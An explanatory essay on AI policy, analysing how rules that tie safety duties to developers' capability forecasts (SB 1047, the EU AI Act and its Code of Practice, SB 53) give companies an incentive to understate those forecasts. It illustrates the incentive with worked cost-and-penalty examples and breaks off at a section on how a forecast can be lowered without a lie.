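# Incentives for AI developers to understate forecast capabilities when forecasts trigger obligations

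## Capability forecasts, triggers and what the duties cost

A capability forecast is an AI developer's prediction, made before or early in training, of what a new model will be able to do. Some AI rules, and many proposed ones, attach legal duties to these forecasts. Developers must secure, test or report on a model they expect to reach a stated level of ability, and they have fewer duties for a model they expect to fall below it. A trigger is the fact or prediction that brings a duty into force, and a threshold is the level at which the trigger takes effect.

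This arrangement gives a developer a reason to predict low. It may also have reasons to predict high, since investors, customers and recruits all want to hear that the next model will be strong. Shading a forecast means moving it away from one's best estimate because of the consequences it will have, whether or not anyone states a falsehood. A developer's room to shade depends on how well anyone can predict a model's abilities, and its incentive to do so depends largely on what the duties cost.

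### How a model gets its abilities

A large language model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model. At each point the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers often quote it as perplexity, the same information on another scale. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

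A pretrained model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training, the training that follows. They show the model examples of good answers and train it on people's preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths problems, programs and other tasks many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning has grown fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took more than ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of its predecessor, o1.

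Post-training can greatly improve a model's capabilities without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which leaves post-training to explain nearly all of the progress in between.

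### How developers forecast

Testing a frontier training run at full size would cost as much as the run itself, so developers train a series of small models instead. They plot each model's loss against the compute used to train it, fit a curve and extend it to the planned size. This method works well for predicting loss. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, provided the developer follows a particular recipe for adjusting training settings to model size.

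The proviso matters because developers keep changing how they train models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast too little improvement, even in good faith. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that explanation, though OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. OpenAI had results from small training runs, so it presumably saw the change coming before outsiders did.

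Legislators care less about a model's loss than about whether it will be able to break into computer systems or help someone make a pathogen, and predicting such abilities from loss is the weak step. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how predictability declines in multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. When only the listed answers were counted, the share of questions with such a close link fell to about 40%. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the link further. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers also change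 as models grow. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong answers.

The problem extends beyond multiple choice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest it was noisy, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The jumps are especially awkward for safety rules. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that small models all perform alike on such tasks, so a forecaster has no trend to extend. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Two honest analysts can therefore reach different forecasts from the same runs,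 and an analyst who prefers one forecast can reach it through defensible choices of method.

These studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Averages over many tests are also easier to predict than results on single tests, so a developer can probably forecast its next model's overall score more accurately than its skill at any one dangerous task. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment reprinted by the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

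Post-training makes capability forecasts more uncertain. Khatri and colleagues describe scaling reinforcement learning as "more art than science", but they made real progress in predicting its results. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a reinforcement-learning run and extended it to 100,000, and the run followed the extended curve closely. But the method needs data from the early part of the run, so it cannot produce a forecast before reinforcement learning begins. It also predicts success on new maths problems of the kind the model was already practising, which is little evidence about abilities the developer has not thought to test.

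In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use thousands of downloadable models to estimate directly the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models predicted the best scores in the next period to within two percentage points. In mathematics, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The researchers tested the curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered, but the developer of a record-sized model has to forecast beyond any such range.

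Forecasters who watch only loss seem to miss large gains. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

### Plan, forecast, measurement and classification

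Legislators who want to attach a duty to a model can ask its developer for four kinds of statement, which discussions of AI rules often don't distinguish.

| | What the developer states | Example | What an inspector can check the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | What it intends to do | The training compute it will spend | Budgets, chip orders, reserved machines |
| Forecast | What the model will be able to do | Its score on a hacking test after post-training | The method and the inputs, but not the answer |
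| Measurement | What the model did | Its score on that test last week | The score, by running the test again |
| Classification | Which legal category the model falls in | "High risk" under a given rule | Whether the definition fits the stated facts |

A capability forecast is harder to verify than a plan. Both concern the future, but the developer controls whether a plan is carried out, and an intention to spend a billion dollars leaves evidence. An inspector can examine the small training runs behind a forecast, question the choice of curve and search staff emails for a different number, but cannot compare the forecast with the model until the model exists. By then, the forecast has already determined which duties applied during training. A classification based on a forecast has the same weakness, even if it looks like a finding of law.

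Measurements can also be manipulated. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text containing that letter. They think an auditor would spot such a crude trick, but that subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. An auditor checking a measurement can at least examine the model, unlike one checking a forecast made before the model exists.

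One reason to base a rule on forecasts is that some duties come too late if they wait for a measurement. Security is the clearest case. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has the model for good. Strong protection takes months to build, so a developer that starts after the final tests has already left the weights exposed. Anthropic accepted this logic without a legal order in November 2026. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

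A rule could instead rely on planned compute, which requires no prediction. But the same compute produces more capable models each year, as the rising mathematics scores reported by Zhang and colleagues illustrate, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops matching the level of danger it was meant to indicate. Tests on a half-trained model help somewhat, but they come after the developer has had to decide how to guard the training run and before much of the post-training that could change the result.

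### What the duties cost

The duties under discussion in late 2026 range from paperwork to a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the ones that Amodei wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of employees, and a speed limit on AI systems' improvement of AI. A developer subject to such duties pays in several ways:

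- Delay, when it may not start training or release a model until it has met some condition.
- Security, including guarded buildings, isolated computers and slower work for researchers who lose easy access to the weights.
- Testing, in fees to outside evaluators and in computing time.
- Staff time. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, observed that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from building capabilities to safety work.
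- Disclosure to rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A forecast of an unreleased model would tell them more.
- Exposure to liability, since a developer that has predicted a dangerous ability in writing can hardly tell a court later that the harm was unforeseeable.

Delay can cost more than all the other costs combined. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A late model does not stop those sales, because customers keep paying for the older ones. But if a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each week of delay forgoes $130 million. By comparison, a hundred safety specialists at $1 million each would cost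 $100 million a year. The tenth and the salaries are invented for illustration, and revenue is not profit (Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter), but the gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold even if either assumption were far off.

Competition makes delay more harmful to a developer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A developer can make up some of the lost time because its researchers can keep finding better training methods while the big run waits. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company released from a limit could catch up very quickly for this reason. Customers who signed with a rival in the meantime are harder to win back. Several of the other costs also cause delay in practice, since a developer that must finish a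 security upgrade before training loses time as well as paying for the upgrade.

A hypothetical developer has sales of $100 million a week. A rule requires stronger security before training starts on any model forecast to score 150 or more on a capability index, and adding it would delay training by eight weeks. If the new model would raise sales by a tenth, the delay would cost $80 million. From small training runs, the developer's forecasters estimate that the model will score 134 before reinforcement learning. That stage added 14 points to one earlier model and 20 to another, so they add 17, for an honest best estimate of 151. A colleague suggests that 15 is a more prudent assumption, which lowers the forecast to 149 and avoids the duty without putting anything false in the file. If the finished model scores 153, the honest forecast was two points too low and the lowered one was four points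 too low. Past gains differed by six points, so an inspector could not tell from the result which forecast the developer had believed.

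## AI rules that rest on a developer's own prediction

Few AI duties in force in December 2026 depend on a capability forecast. Most depend on a developer's training compute and revenue, or on tests of a finished model. A 2024 California bill that never became law came closest to letting developers avoid duties by forecasting low capabilities. In the European Union, a low forecast can still help a developer, but only if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, accepts it.

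### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood on 20 March. That version applied to "covered models", which included any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any other that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The developer of a smaller model would therefore have had to forecast its performance to find out whether the bill applied.

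Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build weapons that cause mass casualties, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's prediction had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes after training, including fine-tuning (further training) by outside experts.

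A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and sent it, with its reasons, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make it had to do the following:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- build the means to shut it down completely
- write a safety protocol, follow it and review it every year
- refrain from training at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained
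- test the model's capabilities once training was complete.

The developer's own forecast thus decided whether it had to do this work, and the determination took effect without an official's approval.

By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had renamed the provision a "limited duty exemption", which a developer "may" claim, and loosened its standard. A developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than exclude the possibility. The text added that such assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Few developers could honestly have met the older standard for a record-sized model, because individual dangerous abilities were so hard to predict. The new standard depended more on judgement, which gave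 developers more room to understate what they expected a model to be able to do.

The June text also let a developer claim the exemption for a covered model if its general capability was no greater than that of another exempt model, or of a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Comparing one exempt model with another could have let errors build up. A developer might exempt a model on a low forecast, find it somewhat stronger than expected though still harmless, and then compare the next model with it. After several such steps, a dangerous model could have qualified without a new assessment of its dangers.

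### Honest mistakes under the bill

Both versions would treat a developer that made a mistake in good faith as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped. The March version excluded developers that had relied on an unreasonable determination.

This safe harbour is hard to avoid, because honest forecasts of capability are often wrong, but it gave developers a reason to forecast low. A developer that predicted high capabilities had to pay for security and wait for staff to install it before training, while one that predicted low capabilities could start at once and pay later, and only if the finished model turned out to be dangerous and someone noticed. By then it might have spent months training a valuable model with weak security. The Senate committee also describes the duty to test a finished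 model as applying to developers without a determination. Developers with one had a general duty to re-evaluate their models' capabilities from time to time, but that is a weak way to discover an error within 30 days.

The penalties would not always have outweighed the savings. In the March version, the state's attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The hypothetical developer described earlier could save $80 million by trimming its forecast from 151 to 149. If its model cost $500 million to develop, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $50 million. Courts could also order the model shut down or deleted, which would cost the developer far more, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Whoever signed the certificate risked a perjury charge, but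 a prosecutor would have to show that the signer knew a statement was false, and the trimmed forecast contains no false statement.

### The end of the exemption

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 18 June, lists the elimination of the exemption among amendments that "clarify and strengthen" the bill. Under the amended version, every developer of a covered model had to have security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training. After training, and before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The duties before training thus depended on the size of the planned run, and the later duties depended on an assessment of the trained model.

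By then legislators had also dropped expected performance from the definition of a covered model. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill still let the developer make a reasonable estimate of that cost from market prices at the start of training, but an inspector can check such an estimate against invoices and price lists.

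Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The exemption would have met part of that objection by sparing large models that posed no special danger. A rule based on size alone burdens some harmless models, but exempting them requires someone to judge which models are harmless, and that judgement is a forecast if the duties begin before training.

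### Notice under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page (text in force, consolidated to 27 July 2026), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it.

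Under that last clause, a prediction triggers the duty to notify, but the prediction is about compute. Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason legislators thought they could rely on it. Training takes a great deal of planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how it will enforce the Act, the developer estimates its total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute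 and give notice if either crosses the threshold, so an estimate that is too low only delays notice.

Nobody can say exactly when a plan becomes knowledge. Erben, Negele and colleagues took up the question in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They identified six "knowledge points" at which a developer becomes steadily surer of its compute:

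| Knowledge point | Time | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, the most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The architecture, rough size and amount of data | Compute estimate still loose |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested on small models | Methods may still change |
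| 4. Commitment of resources to pretraining | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved machines | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First figures for actual use | Large sums already committed |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Exact compute | Too late for prevention |

The study recommends the fourth point, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. Its timings are slightly inconsistent. The table puts the commitment of compute at most two weeks before training, while the summary recommends a first notice when the developer settles its allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". The difference matters to an office that needs a month to prepare an evaluation, but either date gives the Commission notice before the main run.

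By the fourth point, the developer has finished its scaling experiments and could forecast both compute and capabilities, but Article 52 requires it to report only the compute. In a footnote, Erben and colleagues mention an approach that EU law does not include. A regulator could ask a developer to predict its model's test results from early evaluations and impose extra requirements if the predictions proved poor. The developer would then have a reason to forecast accurately, since a low forecast would count against it as much as a high one.

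Developers can also understate their compute, and Erben and colleagues warn that some may do so to avoid the duties. They suggest that regulators require two estimates, one from the hardware used and one from the size of the model and its data. Even honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a run might come out at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations by one method and at 0.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, by the other. This ambiguity helps only developers near the threshold, because choosing a method cannot bring a run many times larger under it. Erben and colleagues think the threshold already covered previous-generation models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

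### Where a low forecast can help in Europe

Article 52 lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission's guidelines tell developers who make this argument to include the capabilities they have achieved or anticipate, "including in the form of actual or forecasted benchmark results", for example from scaling analyses. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer is exempt from the duties for models with systemic risk, so a lower forecast can reduce its obligations under a law already in force.

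The Commission has attached conditions to this exemption that SB 1047 lacked. The developer must provide the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. All its duties continue to apply until the Commission agrees, so a low forecast alone does not relieve the developer of them. If the facts change substantially, or the developer learns that it relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Promised safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because under the guidelines a model that needs them is considered to pose the risk.

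The legal standard is also relative, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission also takes into account how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company that plans one of the largest training runs in the world, and tells investors that the result will lead the field, could hardly argue that its model will fall short of that standard. The companies whose forecasts matter most for public safety are therefore the least able to use this argument. It is more useful to a mid-tier developer, perhaps one that trains a specialised model with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations. Even for such a developer, Erben and colleagues expect the argument to be difficult to make before training, when there is no model to examine, and they suggest comparisons with existing models.

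### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include failing to notify the Commission and giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the office sent its first requests on 24 August and put additional questions to the developers of models with systemic risk.

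A fine of this size can outweigh the cost of delay. The hypothetical developer with sales of $100 million a week takes in $5.2 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $156 million, nearly twice the $80 million it would save by avoiding the delay. Evasion would pay financially only if the company put its chance of receiving the maximum fine below about one half. But the Commission has to find that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently, which is easier to establish for an unreported training run than for a cautious assumption about post-training.

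### Timelines in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's fullest request for capability forecasts is in the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the chapter to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed must show compliance another way.

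Under the Code, a signatory defines systemic risk tiers for each main type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, in terms of what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.

Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires each signatory to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes into the signatory's safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted within five business days after the signatory confirms the framework.

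Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of its four tiers for cyberattacks. Its staff think a model could pass that tier in about nine months, but the company writes "12 to 24 months". The Code attaches no duty to that date. The safeguards for the next tier apply once a model reaches it, whether that takes nine months or 24. According to a preamble to the chapter, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. Under the Code's text, the company therefore gains little from giving the later date.

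Other parts of the Code give expected capabilities more weight, though none sets a number at which a duty begins:

- A signatory's security goal, the list of attackers it must be able to withstand, has to take account of the expected capabilities of its models as well as their current ones.
- If a model's risks are reasonably foreseeable to become unacceptable soon, the signatory must take appropriate measures before it proceeds.
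- At least once a year after release, the signatory assesses whether its framework suits the models it expects to develop over the next 12 months.
- Its report on each model describes, in broad terms, how more advanced models may differ in capability.

A company that writes "12 to 24 months" can defend slower spending on security than one that writes "nine months". A later date makes it easier to justify a modest security goal or a finding that no risk is about to become unacceptable. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in risk assessments, based for example on the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the AI Office applied that to timelines, a company whose earlier forecasts gave dates that were too late would need a wider margin the next time.

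Security duties also have an exemption that can depend on a forecast. A signatory need not protect a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. Otherwise, the duties cover the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pretraining run. A developer that wants the exemption during training must either predict how capable the finished model will be or argue that the partly trained version is still weak enough. The exemption resembles the comparison in SB 1047, but it is of little use to the leading developers, whose models are usually more capable than the downloadable ones.

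Signatories define their own tiers, so they can delay the forecast date by setting a tier so high that any honest estimate would put it far off. Martino Lena makes a related complaint about the whole system, that developers' own criteria still partly define compliance and that nobody requires developers to disclose the choices behind those criteria as choices. A regulator comparing two companies' timelines would first have to work out whether their tiers measure the same thing.

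### Industry-wide forecasts

In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office discussed anonymised, industry-wide forecasts as one possible response. Signatories asked what such forecasts would mean for compliance, and their incentives would depend heavily on the answer. If the joint forecast were only background reading, developers could contribute frankly, since no rival would learn which company expected what. But if the AI Office compared each company's own forecast with it, a company that put its next tier two years away when the industry median was nine months would have to explain the difference. That would discourage any one company from giving a late date. It would also give all of them a reason to contribute later dates than they expected, and anonymity would make it harder to find out who had done so.

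The AI Office seems to have published no decision since. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists the topics of a meeting on 17 July 2026, and forecasts are not among them. The participants discussed clauses that let a developer go further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office wants to confine these clauses to exceptional circumstances.

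### American state laws

In 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which has a simpler trigger than any version of SB 1047. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the compute they intend to use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer's duties do not depend on how dangerous it expects its next model to be.

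SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A forecast that understates a model's future capabilities could fall under this ban if the developer published it. But the law does not require developers to publish forecasts of when their models will reach a given level of capability, so a developer can avoid liability for a misleading forecast by making none.

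Whether the New York and Illinois laws apply also depends mainly on compute and company size. Both are imperfect guides to danger, since even a small company can train a capable model, but a developer has much less room to understate them than to understate a capability forecast. Proposals to limit pretraining loss would lose some of that advantage, since a developer would have to predict its next model's loss to know whether it could lawfully finish training the model.

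## The case that developers will understate

In the argument that developers will understate capabilities, a forecast is a business decision. A developer weighs the savings from a low forecast against the risks, much as economists suppose a taxpayer does when deciding how much income to declare. The argument requires only that AI companies respond to incentives and that regulators can seldom prove what a forecaster really believed, not that the companies are unusually dishonest.

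### The basic calculation

Four quantities decide whether understating pays:

- S, the amount a low forecast saves
- p, the probability that the model turns out above the threshold anyway
- d, the probability that the regulator then proves that the developer shaded its forecast
- F, the penalty.

A developer that understates a forecast faces a penalty F only if the model crosses the threshold (probability p) and the regulator then proves that the understatement was deliberate (probability d). The expected penalty is therefore p × d × F, and understating pays when the gain from it, S, is greater than that.

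Suppose a duty would delay a model by four weeks, and each week costs the developer $10 million in lost sales, so that S is $40 million. The model has a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. If it does, the regulator's chance of proving its case, d, is 10%, and the penalty is $200 million. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1 × 200, or $12 million, so the developer gains $28 million on average by understating. Honesty becomes cheaper only if d rises above one third, since 0.6 × 1/3 × 200 is 40. If d stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $667 million.

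Large fines alone may therefore not be enough. The earlier hypothetical developer could save $80 million and faced a maximum EU fine of about $156 million. If p were 60%, the Commission would have to prove shading and impose the maximum fine in about 85% of the cases in which the model crossed the threshold to deter that developer.

However, S is often smaller than the full cost of the duty. If a model crosses the threshold, later tests will usually reveal it, and the low forecast will only have delayed the duty. Suppose the duty is a $40 million testing programme, and the low forecast delays it by six months. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay is worth about $2 million. The developer saves the whole $40 million only in the 40% of cases in which the model stays below the threshold. On average it saves 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 2, or about $17 million. This is still more than the expected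 penalty of $12 million, but a d of about one in seven is now enough to deter understating.

Duties that delay training are different, because a developer that avoids the delay doesn't face it later. If the law requires a four-week security upgrade before training, the developer loses four weeks. A low forecast lets it start training at once and install the upgrade while the model trains, so it loses no time, even if it always expected to need the upgrade. Its S is then close to the full $40 million. The incentive to understate is therefore strongest for the duties that most need a forecast, those that would come too late if they waited for a measurement.

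A developer may also lose more from late discovery than it would have lost by waiting, if it has to withdraw a model after customers have built products on it. S could then be negative. Regulators who catch crossings quickly and then insist on a halt reduce the incentive to understate, without having to prove anything about the original forecast.

### Why shading is hard to prove

Once a model is finished, a regulator can prove that the forecast of its capabilities was wrong. But a single wrong forecast is weak evidence that the developer deliberately understated it, because the regulator would have to show that the developer believed something else at the time.

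Suppose that errors in honest forecasts on a capability index have a standard deviation of five points, so about two thirds of models score within five points of the forecast. A developer predicts 149 and the model scores 153. An honest forecast would be at least four points too low about 21% of the time, compared with about 34% if the developer had subtracted two points from its honest estimate. An inspector who sees the result should therefore be only slightly more suspicious than before. Clearly distinguishing a two-point bias from chance would take about 25 forecasts, or more than twelve years for a developer that starts two major training runs a year.

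Five points may even be too narrow a range when progress speeds up, as it did in early 2026 according to the loss figures that Cotra and Denain examined. Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position had made a forecast that January by extending the older trend. The forecast would have been deliberately low if the developer had already seen the acceleration in its small training runs, and honest otherwise.

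Training compute is easier to check than a developer's beliefs. Erben and colleagues list several methods besides comparing two estimates. Regulators could estimate the size of a training run from cloud companies' records, though obtaining them might take new laws. They could also keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. None of these methods works for beliefs, because no outside company records what a developer's forecasters expected. Whistleblowers, whom Erben and colleagues also want to protect, could reveal it. So could internal messages or a second forecast prepared for another purpose, though a company with careful lawyers will produce few of these documents.

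Punishing every forecast that turns out too low, whatever the developer believed, would replace understatement with overstatement. If a developer's honest estimate is 149 and the threshold is 150, the model has about a 42% chance of crossing. With a $200 million penalty, the honest forecast would have an expected cost of $84 million, so the developer would do better to predict 150 and accept the $40 million duty. The rule would therefore burden many models that never cross the threshold.

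### Why the pull is strongest near the threshold

A developer whose honest estimate is just above a threshold can escape the duty by lowering that estimate slightly. The further the estimate is above the threshold, the larger the change has to be and the easier it is to detect. A model with a higher estimate is also more likely to cross the threshold, so both p and d rise with distance while S stays the same.

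The table shows this for a threshold of 150, a reported forecast of 149, S = $40 million and F = $200 million. The values of p follow from the five-point standard deviation, and the values of d are invented.

| Honest estimate | Points removed | p | d | Expected penalty | Does understating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | $12 million | Yes |
| 153 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.15 | $22 million | Yes |
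| 155 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.30 | $50 million | No |
| 165 | 16 | Almost 1 | 0.90 | $180 million | No |

If developers understate forecasts to avoid obligations, their reported values should bunch just below the threshold. Forecasts far above or below it should roughly match what developers expect. Most understatements should therefore be small. They still matter because, for these models, crossing the threshold determines whether anyone protects the weights during training.

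A law with a single threshold would create this temptation only while a developer's models were passing it. If the law instead set a series of thresholds ten points apart, the temptation would recur, because any estimate within the range they cover would be within ten points of the threshold below it.

### The ratchet effect

A developer may also understate its forecasts when no threshold is near, because a high forecast can lead a regulator to demand more later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), with planners' targets for factories as a leading example.

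In Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus b for every unit of output above the target, and the planner then raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit earns b now but reduces later bonuses. If the interest rate per period is r, that reduction is worth b × λ/(λ + r) today, so the manager's net reward for the extra unit is b × r/(λ + r). If λ is one half and r is 10%, the net reward is only one sixth of b, which gives the manager a good reason to hold output down.

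An AI developer could face a similar problem if its regulator treats each forecast as a baseline. A company that tells the EU's AI Office that its models will reach the next systemic risk tier in nine months can expect questions about its security nine months later. If it revises the date to 18 months, it will have to explain why. A company that gives a later date at the start avoids both the questions and the explanation. In the worked example, if a high forecast also added $20 million of duties in later years, S would rise from $40 million to $60 million, and the regulator would have to prove shading half the time, rather than a third, to deter it.

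Weitzman's planner learns what a factory can do from its output, which the manager can hold back. But an AI developer competes on the strength of its models and can't easily hold back their performance, so a regulator will learn much of what it needs to know when a model is released, whatever the forecast was. The ratchet effect probably matters more for models that a company uses only internally, and for dangerous abilities that only the company tests.

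### How a forecast falls without a lie

A forecaster makes many choices to produce a single number, and can often lower it by several points through choices that are each defensible.

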